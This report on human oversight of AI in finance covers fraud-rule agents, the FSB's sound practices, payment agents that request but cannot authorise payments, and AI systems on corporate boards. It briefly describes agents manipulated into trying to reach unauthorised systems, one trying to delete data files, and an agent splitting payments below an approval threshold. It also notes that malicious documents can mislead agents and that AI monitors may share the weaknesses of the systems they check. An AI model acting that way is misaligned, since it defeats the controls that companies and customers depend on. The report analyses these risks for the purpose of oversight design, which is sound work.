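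The totals also don't show who the 360 blocked customers are. A condition about unfamiliar devices will catch people who have just replaced a stolen phone, and some of them may have no other card. Reading 30 or 40 of the genuine payments that the rule would have blocked takes less than an hour and is likely to reveal such problems. Once approved, the narrowed rule would wrongly block 4,680 payments over a year, compared with 24,700 for the agent's original version.

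Fraud teams have an advantage over lenders in assessing their reviewers. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but a bank can keep running a rejected fraud rule without blocking payments, then use later fraud reports to check whether the rejection was right. For approved rules, the bank can let through a small random share of matching payments and see how many turn out to be fraudulent. Together, these checks would give a fair estimate of each analyst's catch rate and false override rate, but the bank would have to knowingly accept some fraud losses.

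### Ability, authority and incentive

Under the tenth of 12 "sound practices" in the FSB's consultation report, financial institutions should match human oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. For oversight to be meaningful, the people doing it need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

The first two overlap with the British data protection regulator's tests. Analysts can intervene if the bank gives them past payments, a way to run a rule on them, and enough training to question the agent's own results. They have authority if they can refuse a rule even when fraud losses are rising and the department head wants action.

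Looking at incentives goes further than the data protection tests, and it addresses what went wrong with the hometown loans and the approvals screen in Zhejiang. A fraud analyst whose bonus depends on keeping fraud losses low will tend to approve broad rules. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The bank could assess this team on how many customers it wrongly blocks as well as how much fraud it prevents.

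It also recommends that the people who monitor an AI system after deployment not be those who designed it. The bank in the case study has at least part of this separation, because its engineers built the agent and its fraud analysts approve the rules.

The FSB advises institutions to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping, and those whose overrides suggest that the agent is pervasively misaligned. A high approval rate may only mean that the agent is good, so an investigator could check whether the analyst ran each rule on later data and how the approved rules performed once live. The narrowed gift-card rule should count as a change, even if the software records it as an approval.

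Another suggestion is to improve the agent by feeding overrides back to it. This is reasonable, but the bank has to be careful about what the agent learns from. If analysts rarely look at wrongly blocked customers, an agent trained on their approvals will learn to propose rules that analysts like. The approval rate would then rise without the rules getting better.

### Six forms of oversight

Sound Practice 10 lists six common forms of human oversight. The last column below applies each of them to fraud rules.

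| Form | What people do | In fraud control |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every AI decision | An analyst approves each rule |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control with AI's help, for example by responding to its alerts | A second system alerts analysts when complaints about a rule rise |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Minor updates go live alone; analysts see those with low confidence scores |
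| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, and set its guardrails | The head of fraud caps the number of payments a new rule may block |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | An analyst suspends all the agent's rules and restores last week's set |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and provide redress | A customer gets a blocked payment released |

A bank should probably combine these safeguards, because a kill switch is of little use unless somebody is watching, and an appeal helps only the customers who make one.

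The Asian Banker describes the fraud case as the most hands-on of the six forms, since a person approves every rule. That description fits the rules, but the bank's handling of payments is much closer to human-in-command, because people set the limits and the machine acts within them. Whether this bank has a human in the loop therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the rules or the payments, so it helps to ask any firm that uses it which decision the human approves.

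### When the AI is usually right

Bank leaders are starting to worry about what *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) calls automation complacency, in which workers become "glazed-eyed" and miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. The FSB lists related misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the beliefs that AI output is nearly always correct and that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

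The evidence from finance so far is indirect. For example, the Zhejiang officers did worse at peak hours, and the accountants deferred to their software. Outside finance, people in visual search experiments, including simulated baggage screening, missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. These findings don't show what share of the errors a fraud team would catch if its agent were wrong once in 50 proposals, so measurements from inside banks would be more useful.

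Approving rules should be less tedious than approving payments, because there are far fewer rules and each one is a small research problem. A team that gets five proposals a day can spend two hours testing each one. But an agent can easily write many more. If the number rises to 100 a day and the team stays the same size, analysts will only have time to glance at the agent's summary of each rule, though the bank can still truthfully report that analysts approve every one.

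Inattention may also weaken the skill that review depends on. Turner (2026) notes in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* that the FSB's final report identifies workforce deskilling as a risk. Analysts who once wrote rules know how a rule can go wrong, but their successors may lack that knowledge if they have only approved rules.

### Reviewing outputs or answering for the process

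*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the news site Risk.net, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they used the technology.

Suppose analysts approve 50 fraud rules, each as good as the narrowed gift-card rule, and no two rules catch the same payment. The bank then wrongly blocks 18,000 payments every four weeks. That total may be unacceptable even though each approval was defensible. An analyst reviewing the fifty-first rule is unlikely to notice the problem, because that rule also passes its test, so someone has to be responsible for the total.

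Scale is the other reason for doubt. According to The Asian Banker, an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and the FSB's draft accepts that people can't watch every step in real time. For agents, the draft therefore leans towards human-in-command oversight and the use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems, while the institution and its people remain accountable. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reports that some of its members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

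MSP Advisory, in its response to the consultation, objects that the draft identifies each point where the traditional control breaks and then relaxes the control instead of redesigning it. It proposes "decorrelation", which in practice means an AI monitor should not share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If the bank checks its fraud agent with a second agent built on the same model and fed the same payments, both may overlook the customers with new phones. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as they did in the accounting tests, so buying the monitor from another supplier may not be enough.

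The case for human approval is strongest when a single action has serious consequences. Someone responsible for a process manages its average results and corrects errors later, which does little to help a customer whose life savings have already left the account. On this view, a person should explicitly decide each such action, however well the process performs overall. The FSB's draft partly supports this view by recommending human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value. The executives' criticism is compatible with this, because human approval can be necessary for some actions and still be an inadequate way to manage the whole system.

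A harsher criticism is that vague promises of human oversight make flawed systems look respectable. A board or regulator told that analysts approve every rule may stop asking how many customers the rules block. The fraud case encourages this mistake because it presents human approval as a safeguard without evidence that an analyst ever stopped a bad rule. A firm that wants credit for human review should have to say what its reviewers check, how often they intervene and how often they are right.

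Both sides in this argument focus on the bank's own controls. Foveal Risk Advisory told the FSB that Sound Practice 10 treats oversight as purely internal and does not address what happens when an agent's action affects a consumer's payment rights. For a cardholder whose payment is blocked, the most important form of oversight is probably being able to contest the block, and especially how quickly they can reach someone who can release the payment.

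### Flexibility, and the final version

Banks generally liked the draft because it left them room to choose. JPMorgan Chase said it was strongly aligned with practices that are "outcomes-focused, risk-based, and proportionate". The American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance also support the non-prescriptive approach, according to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*.

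*Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. She also chairs the FSB committee to which the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) addressed its comments on the draft.

The argument for flexibility is fairly strong in fraud control, where delay costs money. The narrowed gift-card rule prevents about £111 of fraud an hour. If it waits for approval from 6 pm on Friday until 9 am on Monday, the bank loses about £7,000, and a sudden attack could cost many times that. A sensible compromise would let the agent impose a temporary rule that blocks at most 50 payments an hour and lapses after 12 hours unless an analyst renews it. A rigid requirement for prior approval would forbid this arrangement.

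One weakness of flexibility is that each bank decides for itself which uses are low-risk. Fraud rules look low-risk if the bank considers only its own money, since a mistaken block costs it £15, but they look more serious to a customer whose payment is blocked at the till.

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, moved towards closer human control of agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB called for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and said firms should set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must seek human approval. A trigger for the fraud agent might be any rule that would block more than 100 genuine payments a week or freeze accounts.

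Bankers keep much of their flexibility under triggers because firms set their own. Triggers also address part of the regulators' criticism, since reviewers can spend their time on the proposals that matter. But someone has to check what passes below the trigger, because an agent allowed to act alone on small rules could have the same total effect with 200 small rules as with 10 large ones.

The final report also dropped the draft's recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" under adapted human resources controls. It warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is welcome because controls on staff rely partly on people fearing dismissal, and an agent has no career to lose. Turner mentions a life insurer's tests in which agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one tried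 to delete data files.

All 12 practices remain voluntary. While the draft was open for comment, The Asian Banker pointed out that the final report would go to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, and that its effect in practice may depend on how regulators treat it.

### A senior manager who answers for the rules

Responsibility for a whole process means little until a specific person holds it. Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has assigned it to named individuals in banks. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

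The best-known technology case began in 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main supplier on the project. He was not expected to have checked the code himself. Although the case did not involve AI, a manager responsible for a fraud agent would similarly be answerable for how the bank tests and supervises the agent, without approving every rule.

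This gives one person a strong reason to ask questions that no analyst has to ask, such as how many customers the rules wrongly block in total, how many proposals the team can test in a day, and who can switch the agent off on a Sunday. It also makes it harder for a bank to blame the junior analyst whose login appears beside a bad rule.

The regime has a drawback for AI oversight. A manager who may one day have to prove they took "reasonable steps" will want evidence, and a log showing an analyst's approval of every rule looks like excellent evidence. Personal responsibility could therefore lead to more rubber-stamping, unless regulators also ask for the rejected rules and the test results. The regime also works only within a regulator's reach, and much of the software may come from a supplier abroad. Most financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey did not think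 that primary responsibility for an agent's mistakes should rest with the regulated institution, but it would be unwise for a British senior manager to rely on that view.

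## Payment agents that may propose but not authorise

A payment agent often needs wide access because paying an invoice may involve reading email, looking up the purchase order, updating the ledger and connecting to the bank. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article on a payments news site, warns that this can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. A company may let one piece of software both enter and release a payment, even if it would never let one clerk do both.

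If a payment limit exists only in an agent's instructions, the same software interprets the rule, decides whether it applies and makes the payment. A good model told to "never pay more than €50,000 without approval" will nearly always comply. But if it misreads the rule, or believes a malicious document that says the rule has changed, nothing else prevents the payment.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a design in which the AI agent can only request a payment, not authorise it. A separate system with fixed rules checks each request and, if it passes, authorises that exact action once. The design builds on the reference monitor, a 1970s computer security concept in which every access must pass a checkpoint that the program seeking access cannot bypass.

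### One treasury payment, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer that buys packaging also owes a toolmaker in Stuttgart €42,000, and its treasury department uses an agent to arrange euro payments. The steps in this example follow the design by Gong and colleagues, but the details are invented.

1. The treasury committee approves a mandate. The agent may pay approved suppliers from one euro account, up to €250,000 per payment, until 31 December. Any payment above €50,000 needs two human approvers. The group treasurer owns the mandate and answers for it.
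2. The company registers the agent under its own identity, with a stated purpose and the treasurer as its human owner.
3. The agent reads the invoice, picks a date and a bank, and fills in a request with fixed fields for the recipient's account, the amount, the currency, the mandate and so on. Gong and colleagues call this a financial action intent.
4. The control system checks that the agent's registration and mandate are current, that €42,000 is within the limit, that the toolmaker is an approved supplier and under no sanctions, and that the request uses the current version of the payment policy. At this amount the mandate requires no approval.
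5. The control system issues an electronic token that expires after, say, ten minutes. The token contains a fingerprint of the request, which would be different if a single digit of the amount or account number changed.
6. The software that connects to the bank makes its own check. It sends the payment only if the token is genuine, matches the request, has not expired and has never been used. Sending the payment uses up the token.
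7. The company checks that the tool has arrived and that the bank statement shows the payment. If the tool never comes, the case stays open, with its age, a deadline for escalating it and the name of the person who may write it off.
8. The company keeps one record that links the mandate, the request, the check, the token, the bank's receipt, the delivery and the ledger entry.

The main difference from an ordinary approval workflow is the second check, just before the payment leaves. An ordinary workflow checks a payment and sends it later, and someone or something can change the details in between. The token also covers only this payment, whereas an ordinary access right lets the agent use the account for any payment.

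If the control system breaks down, the agent cannot pay anyone. Gong and colleagues therefore want companies to plan a manual payment process with its own approvers and records. Without one, staff under pressure from suppliers will probably improvise.

If the company replaces the AI model, the agent still cannot authorise anything. But a new model may send more mistaken requests that satisfy every rule, so Han's advice to reauthorise a system after a material change still applies.

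### One request refused, one sent to a person

The same mandate produces different results for larger payments.

| Request | Result | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| €42,000 to the toolmaker | Token issued | All checks passed |
| €120,000 to the toolmaker | Paused for two approvers | Amount above approval threshold |
| €310,000 to a steel supplier | Refused | Amount above mandate limit |

Two approvers can't release the €310,000 payment even if both agree, because the committee never delegated authority for a payment that large. The treasurer has to ask the committee for a larger mandate or pay the supplier some other way.

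For the €120,000 payment, the approvers must be independent of the mandate's owner, so the treasurer cannot be one of them. Their approval covers only that exact request, so if the agent later corrects the account number, they have to approve the corrected request too.

The agent might also propose the steel order as seven payments of about €44,300, each below the approval threshold. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because an agent that tries to get suppliers paid on time may find that smaller requests go through. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total for each supplier over, say, a month, which the control system can enforce because it has a record of what the agent has already spent.

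### Why the refusal code counts as the explanation

Suppose the agent had noted on the steel request that the supplier offers a 2% discount for payment this week. The note might be true and useful to the treasurer, but the system would still have refused the request because €310,000 is more than €250,000.

Gong and colleagues treat only the control system's reason code as the explanation of record. The code follows from fixed rules and stored inputs, so an auditor with the request, the mandate and the policy version can run the check again and get the same answer. The model may give a different rationale if asked again. If the check took the rationale into account, a persuasive one could help get a payment approved.

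This closes part of what Han calls the Verifiability Gap. The company can show why it allowed or refused a payment, even after the supplier has updated the model. But as Han puts it, "logging the verdict does not log the process", so the company may still be unable to show why the agent chose that bank or date.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a reason code also won't satisfy every legal duty to explain. If a lender used this design to pay out loans, the code could show that a loan was within the agent's mandate, but a refused applicant in Europe would still be entitled to know how the lender had assessed her data.

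### The test on 48 synthetic cases

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and ran 48 invented cases through three set-ups. The cases covered treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations, with twelve in each. In the first set-up, the agent had direct access to payments. In the second, the agent's own workflow checked each request beforehand. The third was the separated design.

| | Direct access | Checks in the agent's own workflow | Separated design |
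|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests let through, of 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Valid requests accepted, of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Undelivered services marked complete, of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Record fields filled in, of 13 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

These results were almost certain before the test was run. The 36 unauthorised requests consisted of nine types of violation, each repeated in the four domains. Some fell outside the agent's mandate from the start, while others depended on outdated rules, manipulated instructions, or a change or reuse after the check. The workflow in the second set-up had working checks for four types but no effective defence against the other five, which accounted for 20 requests. Direct access had no checks, while the separated design had a mechanism for every type.

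The test used no live language model, so it did not measure how often a real agent would make such requests or how hard it would try to get around a refusal. Gong and colleagues state that rates of exactly zero or 100% are to be expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. Their result is best read as a software test. It shows that the design can be built and that the code works as described, but it provides little evidence about how the design would perform in a working treasury.

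The test also did not cover stolen keys, colluding staff, a compromised control system or the manual route, and a real attack or accident might well start with one of these.

The false override rate of zero is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only eight tidy valid requests. A control system can wrongly refuse good payments, just as a human reviewer can. Real treasury departments deal with suppliers that have just changed banks, merged or started trading under a new name. A fixed rule may refuse payments to all of them until someone updates the list, and staff who get tired of updating it may ask for looser rules.

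### What rules can enforce and what people must judge

Gong and colleagues classify the elements of governance by how fully software can handle them. They developed these classes for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that several organisations can check without trusting one another's records, but they apply just as well to a company's own control system.

| Class | What software can do | In the toolmaker payment |
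|---|---|---|
| Encodable | Enforce it | The limit, the expiry date, the supplier list, the number of approvers |
| Attestable | Verify who vouched for it and that nobody altered the statement | That the tool arrived, that the invoice is true |
| Human | Record the judgement or pass it to the right person | Whether the mandate was wise, whether the approvers understood the payment |

An authentic attestation can still be false. If a warehouse worker signs for a crate without opening it, the system can prove who signed and when, but the crate may contain the wrong tool.

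The researchers also looked at 1,700 recent transactions on Base, a public blockchain, from addresses associated with automated payments. They found 1,193 that fitted their definition of an authorised payment, worth about $471 in total, with a median of 10 cents. Anyone can use the ledger to confirm who paid whom in those transactions, how much, and that no one used the same authorisation twice, but not whether a company had approved the payment or received what it paid for.

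Adding more rules does not remove the human class. The company could require four committee members to sign before anyone raises the €250,000 limit. Their signatures would prove that four keys approved the increase, but not that the increase was prudent. As Gong and colleagues write, a ledger that enforces granted authority "cannot make that authority legitimate".

Whoever can change the control system may hold more power than anyone named in the mandate. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, reports that the investment firm Two Sigma settled regulatory charges for $90 million in January 2025 after one of its researchers had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. A company that guards each payment but lets one engineer edit the limits has much the same weakness.

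### Permitted payments that are still bad

The separated design clearly separates what the agent proposes from what the company has authorised. It is much less clear that anyone has judged the individual payment, because the committee decided on the whole class of payments in advance, as analysts do when they approve fraud rules.

The toolmaker's invoice might be for a tool that the factory cancelled last month. The supplier is approved, the amount is within the limit and the token matches the request, so the company pays an invoice it authorised by mistake. The delivery check may reveal the problem later, but then the company has to ask for its money back. Gong and colleagues recognise the danger of a "valid but wrong" instruction, which a machine can repeat many times before anyone reviews it. Irreversible settlement makes the damage harder to undo.

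Some bad decisions show up only when payments are viewed together. Suppose the mandate lets the agent accept an exchange rate up to 0.5% worse than the market rate, and the agent keeps choosing a convenient bank whose rate is 0.4% worse. On €20 million of payments a year, that costs €80,000 without breaking a rule. The CFA Institute post describes a similar case in which a portfolio becomes dangerously concentrated even though no single trade breaches a limit.

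PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a warning from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, that treasury agents built on similar models with similar goals could create "herd behavior". If thousands of them moved cash out of the same bank on the same morning, every transfer might be within its mandate and each company's own totals might look fine.

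Limits also tend to loosen over time. The CFA Institute post warns that firms widen a setting to reduce interruptions and never tighten it again. It suggests that investment committees regularly review how often an agent operates close to its limits. A treasury committee could do the same, and have someone examine a random sample of the payments that no person approved, to check more than whether they were permitted.

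### An AI cash manager that chose when to ask

The prototype tested the controls without a model. An earlier experiment, reported in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tested a model largely without the controls. It asked ChatGPT's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. Large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment immediately and in full. The cash manager has to keep enough money available for urgent payments without delaying the others or tying up more money than necessary.

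The researchers ran three simplified scenarios ten times each, in a new session every time.

| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment possible next | Hold both | 10 |
| $10 available; $1 and $2 payments waiting; 90% chance of receiving $2; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 |
| How much money to set aside, at a cost, for several periods with likely receipts | $5 | 8 |

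Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. The model's answers were consistent, but consistency doesn't show that they were right. In the first scenario, the model held both payments in all ten runs, even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. The prompt included no figure for the cost of a delay, so we can't tell whether this was prudent or far too cautious.

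The usual answer in the second scenario is hard to defend. Whether the bank sends the $1 or the $2, it can cover the urgent payment if the expected $2 arrives and will fall short if it doesn't. Sending the $2 would therefore have settled twice as much with the same chance of a shortfall. The researchers call the answer "not fully optimal". The model's stated reason was to preserve as much liquidity as possible, but holding both payments would have preserved more.

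In the third scenario the model gave a sensible answer for a poor reason. According to a summary of its reasoning, it estimated the probability of having to borrow at 0.045% by counting only the case where both expected receipts failed, although one failure is enough to leave the bank short. If the receipts are independent, the prompt's figures give a probability of about 1.8%, which is 40 times higher. The bank should probably still set aside $5, because setting aside another $5 would cost more than the risk it removes. But a treasurer who relied on the explanation would badly underestimate the risk of having to borrow, which is a good reason to keep a model's rationale out of the authorisation.

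The model acted mostly as an adviser in these tests. In another, it filled in an online form about payment decisions by itself. Some questions described a client who usually sends $1 million to $5 million but suddenly requests several $50 million transfers. The agent tended to refer such cases to a person.

That is encouraging, though the form offered verifying or flagging the transfer as possible answers. The agent also decided when to ask. In the separated design, a fixed rule determines when it must ask, so a $50 million transfer would stop at the threshold even if the agent detected nothing odd. But a fixed rule would miss a strange request for $40,000 that a good model might detect.

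A company can use both fixed limits and a language model if the model can request more review but never less. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a share-trading tool built this way. A language model reviews each proposed trade and can block or flag it, but it cannot propose a trade or loosen a limit. The software also recalculates the price change behind each warning and overrides the model's category if it is wrong. The tool has no real customers yet, so nobody knows how often its warnings would be useful.

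### Where to set the approval threshold

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, has published a framework similar to Gong and colleagues' design, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It developed SAFR with eight firms, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and Visa. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026), an engine checks each proposed action against the agent's rules. It then allows the action, allows it but flags it for later review, holds it for a person, or refuses it. Flagging suits payments that the firm can recover, since the review happens after the money has gone.

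Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The central bank is also writing its broader AI guidelines as principles rather than fixed technical rules, so firms will probably have to choose their own thresholds.

Live schemes in 2026 differ mainly in who must approve a payment. BeInCrypto's *Banks Hand AI Agents the Wheel On-Chain, Sygnum Goes First* reports that at the Swiss bank Sygnum, an agent plans blockchain transactions and the client signs each one on their own device. In effect, transactions of any size need the client's approval. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions.

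Large American banks are stricter with agents they do not control. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised connections can still read balances. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America believes a person should approve money leaving an account, and is working out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorises.

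Their caution is reasonable while liability is unsettled, but it also serves their interests. Albu notes that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more, so a rule that stops outside agents from moving money also helps banks keep those deposits.

A company setting its own threshold can extend the break-even calculation for reviewers to find the amount at which review starts to pay. As before, *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. If each review costs *r*, each wrongful stop costs *d*, and the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment that gets through, review is worthwhile for payments above

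(*r* + *f*(1 − *p*)*d*) / (*p* × *c*)

The first row below uses the invented figures for the better supplier-payment system, which gets 0.5% of payments wrong and costs £2 per review. The other rows change one figure at a time.

| Payments | Review worthwhile above |
|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | about £1,000 |
| First payments to a new account, 5% of them wrong | about £100 |
| Payments where the company would recover 90% of its loss | about £10,000 |
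| Ordinary payments with two careful approvers at £20 in total | about £7,000 |

The last row assumes that the second approver catches nothing extra, which is too pessimistic if the two approvers check payments separately. Even so, a single threshold for every payment is a poor choice. The manufacturer would do better to send the first payment to any new account to a person, almost regardless of amount, and let larger payments to familiar suppliers go through.

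The formula can mislead a board if reviewers have stopped paying attention. With a catch rate of only 20%, the threshold for ordinary payments rises to about £3,000, so following the formula would mean reviewing fewer payments. Before raising the threshold, the board should find out why reviewers miss so much, and whether they check the invoice or only the agent's request.

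## AI systems given a seat on company boards

A committee sets a treasury agent's mandate under authority from the board. Two investment groups have given AI systems seats on their boards. International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, gave its system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting seat in 2024. Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company that controls Kazakhstan's main oil, uranium, rail and power businesses, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat in 2025.

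Fergana News, a news site covering Central Asia, traces the idea of giving an AI system a board seat to Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that gave an algorithm a vote on investments in 2014.

### A member with a vote

The Kazakh government is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the AI system SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history. It uses a Kazakh language model and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

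The government describes SKAI's output as recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but it reported a more modest contribution from SKAI's first meeting. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) credits SKAI with figures on purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. The fund had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers.

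The percentage is right, but the figures for the previous year are odd. They show fewer contracts (414) than producers under contract (516), and the number of contracts then rose more than seventeenfold. One of the numbers is probably a mistake, perhaps only in the press release. A director could settle this by checking the contract register, but would first have to notice the problem.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election on 26 September and the end of 2025. The report gives each member's attendance but not their votes, so outsiders can't tell whether SKAI ever disagreed with anyone or cast a deciding vote. The board decides by simple majority after its committees have examined an issue. SKAI does not sit on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration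 committee, so it has no part in the closest scrutiny of the issues they send to the board.

The fund's documents describe SKAI inconsistently. The 2025 announcement called it an independent member. In the later sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members and four independent directors. All four independent directors are human, and SKAI is listed only as a member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* calls it "a new tool".

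SKAI is also the name of a wider family of AI assistants for the fund's staff. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. If the same model helps managers write a proposal and then votes on it, the fund loses segregation of duties at board level.

Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that investigators detained the fund's chief executive on 11 November on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December, the government appointed a former mayor of Astana as his successor, and President Tokayev called for another overhaul of the fund. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, adds that Tokayev criticised ineffective boards and a procurement system in which the fund writes the rules, does the buying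 and checks its own compliance.

None of this shows that SKAI failed, and an AI that reads board papers may have no way of detecting corruption. But a system trained on the board's decisions since 2008 can learn what the board usually approves, which is a poor guide if the board approved too much.

### An observer without one

IHC announced Aiden Insight in February 2024. According to IHC (2024), the system gives the board insights and risk assessments, and the technology company G42 powers it in collaboration with Microsoft. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes its board position as non-voting.

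At its first board meeting, on 6 May 2024, the system analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends, according to IHC. Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, reports that it connects closely to the company's internal data. A second version runs on IHC's own premises. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* reports that this version gave the board strategic recommendations at its meeting on the first-quarter 2025 results.

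Almost all the evidence that any of this helped comes from IHC, which credits Aiden with enabling "well-informed decisions". It would be more useful if IHC disclosed one proposal that the board changed after seeing the analysis, and how the change turned out.

On paper, IHC separates proposals from decisions much more clearly, because its system advises and people vote. In practice, the two systems may do nearly the same work. An observer has more influence than a voting member if the board always follows the observer's advice and ignores the member.

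### Whether SKAI's vote has legal force

Under Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis, finds nothing in the special law on the Samruk-Kazyna fund that overrides this. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that its board consists of members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov replies, persuasively, that this provision determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible.

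The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which members send in ballots. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, since directors may not delegate their functions, and whether its ballot counts towards a quorum.

Whether SKAI's vote counts makes no difference to most decisions. If five of six human members vote in favour, the proposal passes whatever SKAI does. But the board had six human members between late September and late December 2025, and if they had split three to three, SKAI's vote would have decided the matter, assuming the chair had no casting vote. A deciding vote from SKAI is legally risky because the law allows a director who voted against a decision to challenge it in court if the board breached the required procedure. After an even split, three directors could have brought such a challenge.

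A challenge from the shareholder is unlikely, because the shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Outside investors have more reason to worry, since the board decides on large bond issues and acquisitions. Ospanov advises them to get written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision on procedural grounds.

Kazakhstan's newer law on AI makes SKAI's independence harder still to defend. EY (2025) gives the law's starting date as 18 January 2026, almost four months after SKAI's election. *Article 8. Responsibility and accountability of the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (zakonpravo.kz) requires owners and users to keep constant control of an AI system, each according to their role. The company therefore has to keep constant control of SKAI, which leaves SKAI with little independence from it.

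The same article holds the people and organisations involved responsible for the system's activities. The fund is therefore most likely legally responsible for SKAI's contribution, while the human directors remain answerable for what they decide. It is less clear which individual answers for SKAI's instructions. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will set its prompts and that the public will never know how they framed them. A named executive could answer for those instructions, much as senior managers in British banks answer for their areas.

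### Directors' duties in Delaware and Britain

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows the others to be companies. An AI system still cannot be a director there, because it is not a legal person of any kind.

Whether directors may follow an AI system's advice is a separate question from whether the system may sit on the board. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice, including from software, as long as they make the decision themselves. In a case that followed the collapse of Barings, a bank ruined in 1995 by one trader's hidden losses, the English courts held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it and know the business well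 enough to do so.

Delaware protects directors more explicitly. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers and employees. They are also fully protected when they rely on an outside person whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

An AI system does not fit easily into this list because it is neither an officer nor an outside person. It is probably safest for an officer to present the AI's analysis as part of their own report. The officer then has to understand the analysis, because directors can rely very little on AI output that an officer merely forwards.

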